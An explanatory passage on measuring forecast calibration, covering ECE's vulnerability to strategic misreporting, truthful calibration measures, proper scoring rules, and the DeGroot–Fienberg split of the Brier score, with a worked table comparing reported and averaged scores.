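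A forecaster who learns the outcomes along the way can also choose later forecasts to offset calibration error that arose by chance. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes three batches of events, first coin flips, then events certain not to happen, then events certain to happen. Suppose each batch has 100 events and 54 of the coin flips come up heads. Honest forecasts of 0.5, 0 and 1 then have an ECE of 0.04/3, or about 0.013. But if the forecaster says 0.5 for eight of the events in the second batch, 54 of the 108 events with that forecast happen, and the ECE is exactly 0.

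Hartline and colleagues call a measure *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes its expected value by reporting them. Their measure uses two bins separated by a random boundary q between 0 and 1. It sums S − T over the claims in each bin, squares each sum, adds the two squares, and divides by N². The final value is the average of this result over all possible boundaries.

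To see why this works, write p for the true probability of each claim. In any group of independent claims, the expected value of the squared total is

(Σ (S − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

The first term is zero for honest scores. The second is due to chance, and because every claim is in one bin or the other, its total is the same whatever scores the forecaster reports. The usual squared version of ECE also divides each bin's squared total by the number of claims in the bin, so every occupied bin adds roughly the same amount of chance error, and a forecaster can reduce the total by using fewer bins.

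The proof requires outcomes to be independent, but claims within one response may not be. If two claims tend to be false together, the squared total of a bin that contains both includes an extra term for their correlation. A system could then lower its expected error by giving them scores far enough apart that they share a bin less often.

The measure also assumes that the forecaster reports every score before learning any outcome, as in most tests of language models. Gokul and colleagues prove that if outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be exactly truthful and also reliably distinguish calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones in large samples. After a rare run of bad luck, honest forecasts can look badly miscalibrated, and the forecaster can then do better by misreporting. But they can make this incentive extremely small by subtracting an allowance for chance from an existing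 measure, treating negative results as zero, and adding a small multiple of the mean squared error. If the existing measure is the smooth calibration error, the result of honest forecasting is within a factor of the best possible result, and that factor approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows.

### Proper scoring rules

The squared error in this last method discourages misreporting because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that for each claim, the true probability has the lowest expected penalty. If a claim has a probability p of being true and a forecaster gives it a score s, her expected squared error is

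p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on s, and it is smallest when s = p. Since the penalty for one claim doesn't depend on any other claim's score or label, a forecaster can't offset one error with another, and correlation between claims makes no difference.

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score measures more than calibration, so perfectly calibrated predictions can still have a high Brier score. A low Brier score is also easier to achieve on questions with predictable answers, so Brier scores alone are not enough to compare systems tested on different questions.

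The theorem of DeGroot and Fienberg splits the Brier score into a calibration part and a *refinement* part. The refinement part is smaller, and so better, the closer the truth rate at each score is to 0 or 1. Applied to the test of 1,000 claims, the split gives

| Scores | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
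| The average, 0.698, for every claim | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.218 | 0.219 |

Averaging the scores improves both measures of calibration but worsens the Brier score, because the loss of refinement is much larger than the gain in calibration. A developer who chose between the two systems by ECE would pick the one with constant scores.

When scores are continuous, estimating the two parts requires bins, so the split has the same problems as ECE. The total can still be computed without bins.
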